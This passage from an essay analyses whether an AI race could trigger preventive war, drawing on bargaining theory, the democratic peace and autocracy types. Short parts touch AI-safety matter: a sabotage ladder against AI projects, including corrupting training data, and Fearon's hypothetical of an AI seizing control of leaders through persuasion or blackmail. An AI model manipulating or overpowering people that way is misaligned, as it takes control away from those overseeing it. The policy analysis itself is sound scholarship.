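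Peace is more likely in Powell's own version, because the weakening state keeps everything that both sides save by not fighting. If war destroys a share *d* of the prize and both states are very patient, the weakening state attacks only when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d* / (1 − *d*). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the drop must be more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half or more, no drop is large enough. By that reasoning, a leader who expects a war to go nuclear should not start one to stop a rival's AI program, however alarming the program is. The danger comes from leaders who think they can attack without starting a nuclear war, or who think losing the race would be as bad as one.

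### The case that AI invites attack

Economic growth usually shifts power between countries over decades, but AI could shift it much faster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state which saw its rival close to superintelligence would have reason not to wait. If the rival kept control of its system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. They expect China would act if the United States ran a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a US congressional commission recommended in 2024.

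Delaney explains why a promise of good behavior might not help. If a country with superintelligence could guarantee to leave other states alone and share the wealth, accepting its superintelligence would be much better than risking a nuclear war. But governments keep treaties partly because other governments can punish them for cheating, and no one could punish a state with a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks a country that builds superintelligence alone is more likely than not to gain such an advantage. A reader who had also studied the question put the chance below 10 percent, because nuclear powers are so hard to disarm. If the reader is right, a rival could still protect itself after losing the race, which removes most of its reason to attack.

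Leaders have often tolerated being behind in other weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives two examples. Germany launched 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 while Britain launched 29, yet the German fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads to the American 3,700. But policymakers seem to regard AI as a contest in which second place means helplessness. A leader who believes this has a reason to act early, whether or not it is true.

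A rising state can sometimes reduce the danger of war by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states which gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, so that nobody had a reason to attack them. A state that is ahead in AI might similarly share computing power or its most capable models, though sharing a dangerous technology has risks of its own. Delaney suggests building an AI that would refuse to help its own government overpower other countries, but rivals would have to be convinced that it would refuse.

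The lagging state can also make losing the race less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States build up its resilience and ability to counter AI-enabled forces, however the race goes. In the worked example, measures that raised the later chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.4 would lower the threshold for attack from 0.35 to 0.20.

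### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could prevent a race to superintelligence. They call the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each state warns the others that it will disable any project that seems likely to give its owner a decisive advantage or to escape control. A government has less reason to start such a project if it expects its rivals to disable it.

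Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks. A state begins by spying on a rival's developers, and may then secretly sabotage their work, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The next step is an open cyberattack on a data center's cooling system or power plant. Missile strikes on data centers come after that, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. The last step is to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Their model for the early steps is the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

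Such attacks would be hard to prevent. No current defense can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. An underground one might take three to five times as long to build, and insiders or hackers could still attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep data centers vulnerable, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses. They also recommend building the centers far from cities and allowing inspections so that nobody bombs one that only runs consumer chatbots.

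The worked example makes easy attacks less reassuring. If a state can cripple a rival's project with a few lines of code, its *c* is very low, so even a small expected loss of power could make sabotage worthwhile. The arrangement prevents war only if the rival accepts the damage without retaliating, or never starts the project because it expects an attack. After an attack, the rival's leader would have to decide whether to retaliate, probably without being certain who was responsible.

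*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an American Manhattan Project in a single desert compound, and their case is stronger for a project like that than for one spread across many ordinary data centers.

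Even if sabotage works at first, better defenses could make it fail later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert attacks, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, the most dangerous form of escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side would need to be able to monitor and sabotage the other's projects. A side whose projects the other could not monitor and sabotage would be free to race.

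Past attacks on nuclear programs do not settle whether a state could sabotage a rival great power's AI project without starting a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Germany was already at war with the Allies. Attacking a Chinese or American AI project would be much riskier. In the early 1960s, before China had tested a bomb, American officials considered crippling its nuclear program and decided against it.

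### Why leaders might hold back

Fearon doubts that AI gives states a good reason for preventive war. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a state with the most advanced AI still could not safely invade a country able to destroy some of its cities. A disarming strike would need a great many things to go right the first time, without a realistic test. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or choose its moves at random. If the attacker's missile defenses became very good, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

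Fearon also criticizes arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If an AI could take control of a country's leaders by persuasion or blackmail, he says, nuclear weapons might not be among the five most urgent problems. He adds that racing to build such an AI first would make little sense, because nobody could trust their own government with that power. He concedes that states would probably build more weapons to restore their ability to retaliate, and that this would bring its own dangers.

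His argument should reassure a leader who accepts it. Karl Mueller, who also wrote a chapter of the volume, replies in effect that stability depends on what leaders believe. Even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, a leader who thinks the rival will soon be able to carry one out may attack to prevent it.

Rendall and colleagues give three reasons why a leader probably would not attack a rival's AI program. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not work, since cyberattacks may be too weak to stop a program. And the two countries furthest ahead have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

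All three could weaken together. If a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, leaders would find it harder to dismiss the danger, and they might accept a poor chance of success and a larger nuclear risk. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The comparison is limited because President John F. Kennedy could show the world photographs of missiles, while a president worried about an AI program might have only an intelligence estimate.

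In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that affect the risk of such an attack. They are much less alarmed than Hendrycks and colleagues. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders who know little about advanced AI may ignore its dangers, but those who come to believe it will transform the balance of power are more likely to consider an attack.

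Beliefs about AI may also differ between capitals. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American AI projects closely, through espionage if necessary. It also notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Such doubts make a Chinese attack less likely for now. If the doubts proved wrong, Chinese leaders might change their minds suddenly and late, leaving little time to negotiate.

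### Wars that nobody plans

A race could also lead to war without any leader deciding to stop a rival's AI program. AI Frontiers argues that no president or party leader would let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, since the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate part of a launch. But AI can make nuclear war more likely even if people make every decision.

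An AI race could lead to war by leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an incoming nuclear strike and choose a response. Maneuvering hypersonic weapons, which use AI to steer around sensors and defenses, could cut that to less than ten. People under such pressure tend to accept the first idea they hear. Some of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in its first days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to reject them. Xi has reached two understandings on military AI with American presidents, but neither gives leaders more time. He agreed with Joe Biden in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch, as AI Frontiers notes, and his separate understanding with Trump in November 2026 concerns human involvement in military uses of AI more broadly.

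Conventional war is already speeding up. In the first four weeks of the war between the United States and Iran in 2026, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and both sides used AI to find and track targets. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but in a war between nuclear powers, strikes at that pace might hit radars or command posts that also serve nuclear forces before any leader had considered how the other side would interpret the attacks.

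Speed matters more if striking first brings a large advantage. In the earlier example, the territory is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. If the stronger state has a 75 percent chance of winning when it attacks first but only a 50 percent chance when it is attacked, it needs at least 65 to stay at peace. Its rival, which would have an even chance if it struck first, needs at least 40. Together they need at least 105, so no division of the territory can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that states have ever faced such an extreme case. In 1914 leaders believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such beliefs mainly make other disputes harder to settle. With AI, though, the weapons might be new and untried, so a record of peace would offer less reassurance.

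The sides may also misjudge which of them is stronger. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces, while its rival was counting on the breach. Both would then expect to win. In the RAND volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, so rapid and open progress might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself causes accidents and conflict. Kreps's argument depends on openness, and governments that are racing are unlikely to be open.

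The threat of sabotage could lead a government to retaliate for an attack that never took place. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. For the same reason, a government could blame an ordinary failure on a rival. To avoid this mistake, somebody would have to tell the president or the general secretary how uncertain the evidence was, and the leader would have to listen.

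### Taiwan

A race over AI could most easily lead to war over Taiwan. China claims the island, the United States supports it, and Taiwan's factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

Taiwan's chips create a commitment problem. Fearon observes that some territory is hard to bargain over because it is a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few tiny islands from Finland to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell shows that concessions need not cause this problem if each shifts the balance of power only slightly, but the problem arises when one concession produces a sudden jump in power. Gaining control of Taiwan's chip factories could produce such a jump if they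 survived a war in working order.

Taiwan's chip factories might also be worth attacking. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the destruction of chip supply chains among the extreme forms of sabotage. China could do great damage to American AI by blockading Taiwan or bombing its factories, without striking the United States. China would lose less by doing this if its companies had less access to Taiwanese chips. American export controls may therefore slow Chinese AI but also remove one reason for China to leave the factories alone.

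None of this by itself makes an invasion likely. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, and a war would do enormous damage to both countries. A Chinese leader would have to judge whether the United States would fight and whether the factories mattered enough to accept that risk. An American president would have to decide how much to risk for the island, and might choose to fight mainly for its chips or mainly for its people and democracy.

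### Smaller wars

Great powers can also be drawn into other countries' wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that research on AI and war has neglected this route. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since records began in 1946. India and Pakistan now have backing from rival great powers for the first time. In Sudan, six outside states are involved, and Russian and American naval forces operate near each other.

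Kempkey and colleagues estimate how often smaller wars could grow into great-power wars. They multiply the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers back opposite sides, the chance that this leads to escalation, and the chance that attempts to calm the situation fail. When diplomacy usually works, a small drop in its success rate can raise the risk sharply. If the share of dangerous confrontations that leaders defuse falls from 95 to 90 percent, the number they fail to defuse doubles. Kempkey and colleagues fear that AI will cause such a drop, because leaders would have less time to talk and autonomous weapons would make it harder for a patron to restrain its ally or deny involvement.

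They describe the Cold War rate of such escalation as zero, and credit both luck and careful crisis management. But the Korean War, which the standard lists count as a great-power war, escalated in this way, and leaders' judgement mattered at each stage. After North Korea invaded South Korea, President Harry Truman chose to intervene and later to let his forces advance north. As they approached China's border, Mao Zedong chose to send troops against them.

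Smaller wars can raise the risk of great-power war even when the great powers stay out of them. Countries in the Sahel and the South Caucasus have been changing patrons, which gives the great powers more to quarrel about, and disinformation from these conflicts makes it harder for leaders to know what is happening. Armies can also test AI weapons in battle. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are already exchanging military knowledge, and each success gives rivals a reason to speed up their own programs.

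Kempkey and colleagues judge that more small wars would probably raise the risk of a great-power war as AI advances. They are confident about the direction of the effect but not its size, and they do not estimate how it compares with the risk of a direct clash over AI or Taiwan. New technology could help mediators verify ceasefires or expose false reports, but that will depend partly on whether leaders in Washington, Beijing and Moscow want the small wars to end.

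## Democracies, autocracies and war

In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that republics would be slow to go to war, because the citizens who had to consent to a war would also have to fight and pay for it. Political scientists have since found that democracies rarely, if ever, fight each other. This pattern, called the *democratic peace*, is one of the strongest regularities in the study of war, but it applies only between democracies, so it does not cover the United States and China.

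### Three claims

Research on democracy and war contains three claims that are easy to confuse. The *dyadic* claim is that two democracies rarely fight each other. The *monadic* claim is that democracies are more peaceful than other states, whether or not they are dealing with another democracy. The *systemic* claim is that the world has less war when more of it is democratic.

The dyadic claim, that democracies rarely fight each other, has by far the best support. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a Stanford review of the research, begins with Dean Babst, who in 1964 checked a list of 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. Most later studies agree, and Hegre's literature review, *Democracy and Armed Conflict* (2014), concludes that the lower risk of conflict between democracies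 largely holds up. Democracies also seem to coerce each other less. *Ballots and Blackmail* finds that pairs of democracies are significantly less likely than other pairs to make demands backed by military threats.

The monadic claim, that democracies are more peaceful in general, has much weaker support. Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali studied disputes from 1816 to 1976 and found that democracies were no less likely than other states to start or join them, though they were less likely to escalate them. *The Hazard of War* (Raknerud and Hegre 1997) starts from the apparent paradox that democracies are at war as often as autocracies even though they rarely fight each other.

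Evidence is mixed on whether the world becomes more peaceful as more countries become democratic. Maoz and Abdolali found that periods with a larger share of pairs of democracies had more conflicts overall but fewer wars. The effect of democracy is also hard to isolate, because there is only one world to study and it became richer and better armed as it became more democratic.

An invented example shows how the dyadic claim can be true and the other two false. In a world of 20 countries, two autocracies have a 1 percent chance of going to war with each other in any year. A *mixed dyad*, which pairs a democracy with an autocracy, has a 1.4 percent chance. Two democracies never fight. If 5 of the countries are democracies, each of them faces 15 autocracies and can expect 0.21 wars a year. Each autocracy faces 14 other autocracies and 5 democracies, and can also expect 0.21. The total number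 of wars depends on how many democracies there are:

| Democracies among the 20 countries | Expected wars per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 1.85 |
| 15 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 0 |

The first few democracies make this world more warlike, because each new one turns many autocratic pairs into mixed ones. War falls below its original level only when about half of the countries are democratic. The real rates are uncertain, but the example shows why evidence about pairs of democracies is a poor guide to how a democracy will treat an autocracy.

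### Why democracies might not fight each other

Kant's explanation was that voters bear the burdens of war. This is probably partly right, but those burdens would make democracies reluctant to fight anyone, and democracies have fought autocracies many times.

Explanations based on shared norms avoid this difficulty. The political scientist Bruce Russett argued that people in democracies are used to settling arguments by compromise and expect the same of other democracies, but not of autocracies. John Owen added that each side must see the other as a liberal democracy. By his account, Britain and the United States could fight in 1812 because they did not see each other that way or were not yet truly liberal. This makes the theory harder to test, since people often decide that a country is illiberal after they have quarreled with it.

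In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999), Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues base their explanation on how many people a leader must please to stay in power, without relying on norms. Suppose a leader at war has $10 billion to spend either on rewarding supporters or on the war. An autocrat who depends on 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $10 million, which may keep them loyal even if the war goes badly. A president who depends on 50 million voters can give each of them only $200, and would do better to spend the money on winning.

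Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that democratic leaders try harder in wars and avoid wars they might lose, because defeat is more likely to cost them their jobs. Two democracies make poor targets for each other, since both would fight hard. A weak autocracy doesn't pose the same risk, so the theory can explain why democracies fight small colonial wars as well as why they leave each other alone.

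Another explanation is that democracies debate war openly, in parliaments and newspapers, so a foreign government can see how much support a threat has. If the opposition backs a president's threat, the president is probably not bluffing. Open debate therefore reduces the problem of private information, and it also makes surprise attacks harder to prepare. Benjamin Goldsmith and colleagues, whose work Democracy Action Lab summarizes, put more weight on competition between parties. A leader facing a strong opposition has to justify a war, and a war against another democracy is especially hard to justify.

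### Audience costs

Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) gives the best-known version of the argument about information. It concerns *audience costs*, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat or promise and then backing down.

Suppose two countries dispute an island. For one leader, giving it up would be a loss of 3 and going to war a loss of 5. A private threat from this leader is not believable, because backing down is the smaller loss. If the leader makes the threat on television, backing down would also mean a loss of 4 in votes and reputation, for a total of 7. War is now the smaller loss, so the rival has reason to take the threat seriously. A leader who never intended to fight would be less willing to run this risk, so public threats help separate serious leaders from bluffers.

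In Fearon's model, the domestic political penalty for backing down grows as a public confrontation continues. Democratic leaders should face a larger penalty because voters can remove them, so two democracies should find it easier to judge each other's intentions. But if both leaders have made public threats, both may reach the point where they would rather fight than back down.

Voters seem to punish leaders who make empty threats. In early 2023, a team of political scientists ran an experiment on these audience costs in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 attentive respondents in each country. They found the effect in all seven countries, but it was about half as large as in the original American research.

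It is less clear that audience costs matter in real crises. Researchers who looked for them in crises since 1945 found hardly any examples. Leaders usually avoid threats that clearly commit them, and voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. Autocratic governments may not understand that a democratic leader can no longer back down without political damage. Democracies may not have an advantage anyway, because party elites or generals can also punish an autocrat who backs down. An analysis of militarized disputes found that most autocracies generate audience costs about as well as democracies do.

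Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser raised a more basic problem in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). Earlier studies had found that countries were less likely to resist when a democracy threatened them, but many of the incidents in the data, such as clashes between patrol boats, involved no coercive threat. Using data on actual threats, Downes and Sechser found that democracies were no more successful than other states. Defenders of audience costs can reply that success is a poor measure, since a leader may make credible threats only in the hardest cases. That is possible, but there is still little direct evidence that democratic threats are more believable.

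In a race over AI, many threats would probably be secret. A president who privately warned Beijing that the United States would sabotage a dangerous project would face no audience costs for not following through. A public warning would be more believable but harder to withdraw, even if the intelligence behind it turned out to be wrong.

### Could something else explain the pattern?

Democracies tend to be rich, to trade with each other and to share allies, so something other than democracy might keep them at peace with each other. Imai and Lo, in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common in pairs of democracies than in other pairs of countries to fully explain this peace. By the same measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung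 cancer.

The hidden condition would have to be 47 times as common among democratic pairs as among other pairs. If 2 percent of other pairs had it, 94 percent of democratic pairs would need to have it. No single yes-or-no condition found in more than about 2.1 percent of other pairs could meet this requirement, because more than 100 percent of democratic pairs would need to have it. Settled borders, for example, are far too common among other pairs to meet it alone. A rare combination of conditions might still meet it, such as two rich countries with settled borders and a shared ally. The calculation does not show which feature of democracy matters.

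*Triangulating War* (2018) examined which pairs of states contribute most to the apparent effect of democracy on war. It re-estimated a statistical model of war 19,856 times, leaving out a different pair each time. Only two of the ten most influential pairs were consistently democratic. The others included enemies such as the United States and North Korea, Iran and Iraq, and Iraq and Kuwait. This suggests that the democratic peace may reflect conflict in a few mixed and autocratic pairs more than unusually peaceful relations among democracies.

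This result is weaker evidence against the claim that democracy causes peace than it may appear, because it would occur even if the claim were true. Nearly all pairs of countries are at peace in nearly every year, so removing one peaceful pair barely changes the estimate, while removing one that has fought repeatedly can change it a good deal. The result also suggests that a few long rivalries account for much of the danger in mixed pairs. Whether the United States and China become such a rivalry may matter more than the average for all mixed pairs.

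### Capitalism, borders and power

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that capitalism explains the peace among democracies better than democracy does. Rich countries depend less on land, which an army can seize, and more on capital, which investors can move abroad. Open financial markets also give governments a way to show resolve without fighting, because investors react when a leader risks a war. In Gartzke's analysis, democracy appeared to add little once he accounted for economic development, financial openness and how similar countries' interests were.

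Allan Dafoe replied to the critics in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* (2011). He reanalyzed Gartzke's data and traced the disappearance of democracy's effect to choices in the statistical model. In a later article, *The Democratic Peace*, Dafoe, Oneal and Russett addressed the claim that the effect had faded as democracy spread. With corrected tests and data, they found that pairs of democracies had become more peaceful as the share of democracies grew after 1816.

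Capitalism may still reduce the risk of war alongside democracy. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, finds that countries with stronger trade ties get into fewer militarized disputes, but the link is clear only between democracies and is weaker or almost absent for other pairs. If Ito is right, the large volume of trade between the United States and China does less to prevent conflict than the same volume would between two democracies.

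Douglas Gibler instead traces peace between democracies to settled borders. He argues that countries with disputed borders need large armies and strong central governments, which makes democracy harder to sustain. Once neighbors settle their borders, they have less to fight about and democracy has a better chance, so peace would come before democracy. The history of France and Germany fits both this account and the view that democracy causes peace. They fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and settled their dispute over the Saar within about a decade of the last one. By then both had democratic governments, but both were also American allies facing the Soviet Union, which could explain the peace too.

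Gibler's theory emphasizes the danger of territorial disputes, whereas most democratic peace theories emphasize the danger of autocratic government. The United States and China do not share a border, but they are on opposite sides of a territorial dispute over Taiwan. A democratic government in Beijing would probably still claim the island.

Christopher Layne, a critic from the *realist* school, which explains war mainly by power and security, studied four crises in which democracies nearly fought each other. Two were between Britain and the United States. The first began in 1861, during the American Civil War, when a US warship stopped the British steamer *Trent*, and the second was a dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895 and 1896. Layne found little sign in government records, public opinion or parliamentary debate that people thought it wrong to fight a fellow democracy. Leaders compared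 military strength and decided that war was too dangerous or not worth it.

Four cases are too few to overturn a pattern based on thousands of pairs, and all four crises ended peacefully. But they count against the strongest version of the argument from norms, and they suggest that democratic great powers may hold back from war for the same reasons as other great powers.

### What voters say

Surveys can test whether people are less willing to attack a country because it is a democracy. *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (Tomz and Weeks, 2025) describes one such experiment, whose best-known version was published in 2013. Tomz and Weeks asked people in the United States and Britain about an invented country that was close to developing nuclear weapons. They told some respondents that it was a democracy and others that it was not, then asked whether they would support a military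 strike. Support was significantly lower when the country was a democracy. Respondents saw a democracy as less threatening and had more moral objections to attacking it.

The 2023 team repeated this experiment in the same seven countries. The effect was clear in five, weaker in Nigeria and not apparent in India. Indian respondents showed the least support for democratic norms in the sample, and the researchers suspect that Indians have also learned from conflict with Pakistan, which has often had elected governments, not to expect much restraint from a democracy.

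In 2025, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy proposed another explanation, arguing that Americans who hear "democracy" imagine a mostly white country and are therefore less willing to attack it. Tomz and Weeks reanalyzed their data. In one earlier survey, only 16 percent of people who read about a democracy thought it was probably majority white, against 6 percent of those who read about a nondemocracy. In Rathbun and colleagues' main experiment, democracy reduced support for a strike by 0.31 points on the survey's scale when the text did not mention race and by 0.25 points when it did, a difference small enough to be chance. In a larger second survey, describing the country as nonwhite appeared to weaken the effect of democracy, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Race may therefore play some part, but it does not explain most of the effect.

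These experiments are unusually relevant to AI because they measured support for preventive strikes on a dangerous technology program. If voters judged an AI program the same way, an American president would find it easier to win support for attacking a Chinese project than a French one. But the invented country had no nuclear weapons yet, and voters might be much more cautious about attacking a country that could retaliate with them.

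*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* ran this kind of experiment in China and found that Chinese citizens were also less willing to use force against democracies. Public opinion therefore cannot explain the democratic peace by itself, since people in an autocracy seem to share the preference. Unlike voters in a democracy, however, they cannot vote out a leader who ignores it.

### Germany in 1914

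Imperial Germany is a hard case for the democratic peace because it had real elections. Men aged 25 and over could vote for its parliament, the Reichstag, which had to approve laws and budgets. In 1912 the Social Democrats, who opposed militarism, won about a third of the vote and became the largest party. If elections were enough to make a country democratic, the First World War would be a large exception, because Germany fought Britain and France.

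But the Reichstag did not choose the government or decide on war. Emperor Wilhelm II appointed and dismissed the chancellor and commanded the armed forces. He could declare war with the consent of the Bundesrat, a council of the German state governments dominated by his own kingdom, Prussia. Germany declared war on Russia on August 1 and on France on August 3. The Reichstag voted on war funding on August 4, after the fighting had begun.

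Britain's Parliament did not vote on a declaration of war either, but the British government needed a majority in the House of Commons to stay in office, and the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, went there on August 3 to make his case. A German chancellor could stay in office without the Reichstag's support as long as the emperor wanted him.

Melvin Small and J. David Singer, who doubted that the democratic peace was statistically significant, proposed a definition of democracy in 1976 that also excludes Imperial Germany. This suggests that leaving Germany out is not just a convenient way to remove an exception to the theory. Their definition required free elections, a vote for at least a tenth of adults, and a parliament that either controlled the executive or was its equal. Germany met the requirements on elections and voting, but not the one on parliament.

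German leaders still had to think about public opinion. In late July the Social Democrats held large demonstrations against war. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg wanted Russia to mobilize first so that Germany would seem to be defending itself. On August 4 the Social Democrats voted for the war loans. Voters who depend on the government for information can support a war they would otherwise oppose. A leader who wanted to strike a rival's AI program would have even more control over the evidence, because almost nobody outside the intelligence agencies could check how advanced the program was.

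The Kargil War of 1999 raises a similar question about who controls the army. India and Pakistan both had elected governments and nuclear weapons when Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir. Pakistan's army had planned the operation, and Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif may not have controlled the decision to launch it. People still dispute how much he knew in advance. Months later the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, overthrew him.

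### The United States and China

The United States and China are a mixed pair, one democracy and one autocracy, so the democratic peace gives no reason to expect peace between them. Gartzke and Weisiger write that there is substantial evidence that mixed pairs are much more prone to disputes than other pairs. They also suggest that hostility between different kinds of government may change over time, so an average over two centuries could be a poor guide to the present.

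Jack Levy's list includes five great powers for most of the Cold War: the United States, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and China. They formed ten pairs, three democratic, six mixed and one autocratic. In the Korean War, China fought the United States, Britain and France, so the war involved three mixed pairs and no democratic ones. That fits democratic peace theory, but the three democracies were also NATO allies from 1949, and an alliance against the Soviet Union would explain their peace just as well.

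David Altman and colleagues examined a pair of countries' average level of democracy separately from the gap between them, and found that countries with different systems could remain at peace if the average was high. On a scale from 0 to 10, a country at 10 and another at 6 average 8, while a country at 10 and another at 1 average only 5.5. The United States and China are much closer to the second pair. If American democracy weakened, their average would fall further. The two countries would also become more alike, but Altman and colleagues found that similarity alone is not enough for peace.

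Maoz and Abdolali found that democracies do start conflicts with nondemocracies. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam concluded that autocracies attack democracies more often than democracies attack autocracies. Stephen Quackenbush and Michael Rudy confirmed that result, but also found that democracies start wars against nondemocracies more often than nondemocracies start them against each other. Data on who started a conflict are unreliable because each side usually blames the other, but an American president who assumed that only Beijing could start a war would be misreading this research.

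The theory of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that an American attack on China would be most likely if an AI system gave the United States a decisive advantage. If democratic leaders choose wars they expect to win, China's nuclear weapons are a strong reason for restraint. A decisive advantage would remove that reason, while American voters would still see China as an autocracy. Chinese leaders who understood this would have grounds to fear losing the race whatever an American president promised, which is a problem for the argument that a democratic lead in AI would be safe.

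Openness also works less well when only one side is open. Chinese officials can follow American elections, congressional hearings and budget fights, though they may mistake a campaign speech for a decision. American officials have far less evidence of what Xi Jinping intends. The United States might therefore prepare for the worst, and China could read those preparations as hostile.

A democratic China would probably make war with the United States less likely in the long run, if the finding that democracies rarely fight each other applies to great powers. It would also make China and autocratic Russia a mixed pair. The transition could be dangerous. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found that countries becoming democracies are especially likely to fight, although a reanalysis limited that finding to countries with weak executive institutions. Pursuing a democratic transition would therefore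 be a poor way to reduce the risk from AI over the next few years, even if someone knew how to bring one about.

The American system is also less restrictive in practice than on paper. The constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but Harry Truman sent troops to Korea without asking for a declaration. A cyberattack on a Chinese data center would need fewer people and less preparation than the Korean War did, and voters might not learn about it until China had retaliated. In China, much depends on whether anyone in the Communist Party could stop Xi from ordering a similar attack, and studies that put all autocracies in one category cannot show this.

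## Personal rule and war

In October 1964 the leaders of the Soviet Communist Party removed Nikita Khrushchev from power, partly because they blamed him for the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis. They could not have removed Joseph Stalin, who ruled through the same party until he died in 1953. Both men were autocrats, but only Stalin ran a *personalist regime*, an autocracy whose leader no party, army or other group can restrain or remove.

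A forceful personality is different from personal rule. Margaret Thatcher dominated British politics for eleven years, but her own party forced her out within weeks in November 1990. Bashar al-Assad was a soft-spoken former eye doctor, but nobody inside the Syrian government could dismiss him, and he ruled until a rebel army overthrew him in 2024.

### Two questions, four types

The political scientist Jessica Weeks sorts autocracies by whether insiders can punish the leader for a failed foreign policy and whether the people with influence in the regime are soldiers or civilians.

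| | Mainly civilians | Mainly soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders can punish the leader | *Machine*, such as the Soviet Union under Khrushchev | *Junta*, such as Argentina in 1982 |
| Insiders cannot punish the leader | *Boss*, such as Saddam Hussein in Iraq | *Strongman*, such as Gamal Abdel Nasser in Egypt |

The leader of a machine has to keep other senior officials content. These officials gain little from a war and could lose much from a defeat, so the leader has a reason to avoid risky fights and to listen when they object. They can also impose audience costs, much as voters can.

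Officers in a junta can remove a leader too, but Weeks expects them to be more willing to fight. They are trained to look for threats and to doubt that diplomacy will work, and their service may benefit from a military build-up.

A boss has less to fear from defeat because nobody can punish the boss for it. The people who win this kind of power also tend to be unusually ambitious and violent. Strongmen share these traits and also have military training. Weeks expects that training to make little difference, since bosses already tend to favor force.

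An invented example shows how much the fear of removal can matter. Winning a war is worth 10 to any leader. Losing costs the leader of a machine 15, because colleagues will probably take over, but it costs a boss only 4. The leader of the machine should attack only if the chance of winning is above 60 percent, while 29 percent is enough for the boss. Soldiers who think diplomacy will fail also see a cost in staying at peace. If that cost is 2, the threshold falls to 52 percent for a junta and 14 percent for a strongman.

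Bad advice can have as large an effect. If the true chance of winning is 20 percent, a well-informed boss in this example stays at peace, but one whose frightened advisers say it is 40 percent goes to war.

### What the data show

Weeks tested the argument in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), using data on autocracies from 1946 to 1999. Each pair of countries appears twice per year in the data, so Iraq is listed once as a possible attacker of Kuwait and once as its possible target. The outcome is whether the possible attacker started a militarized dispute with the target.

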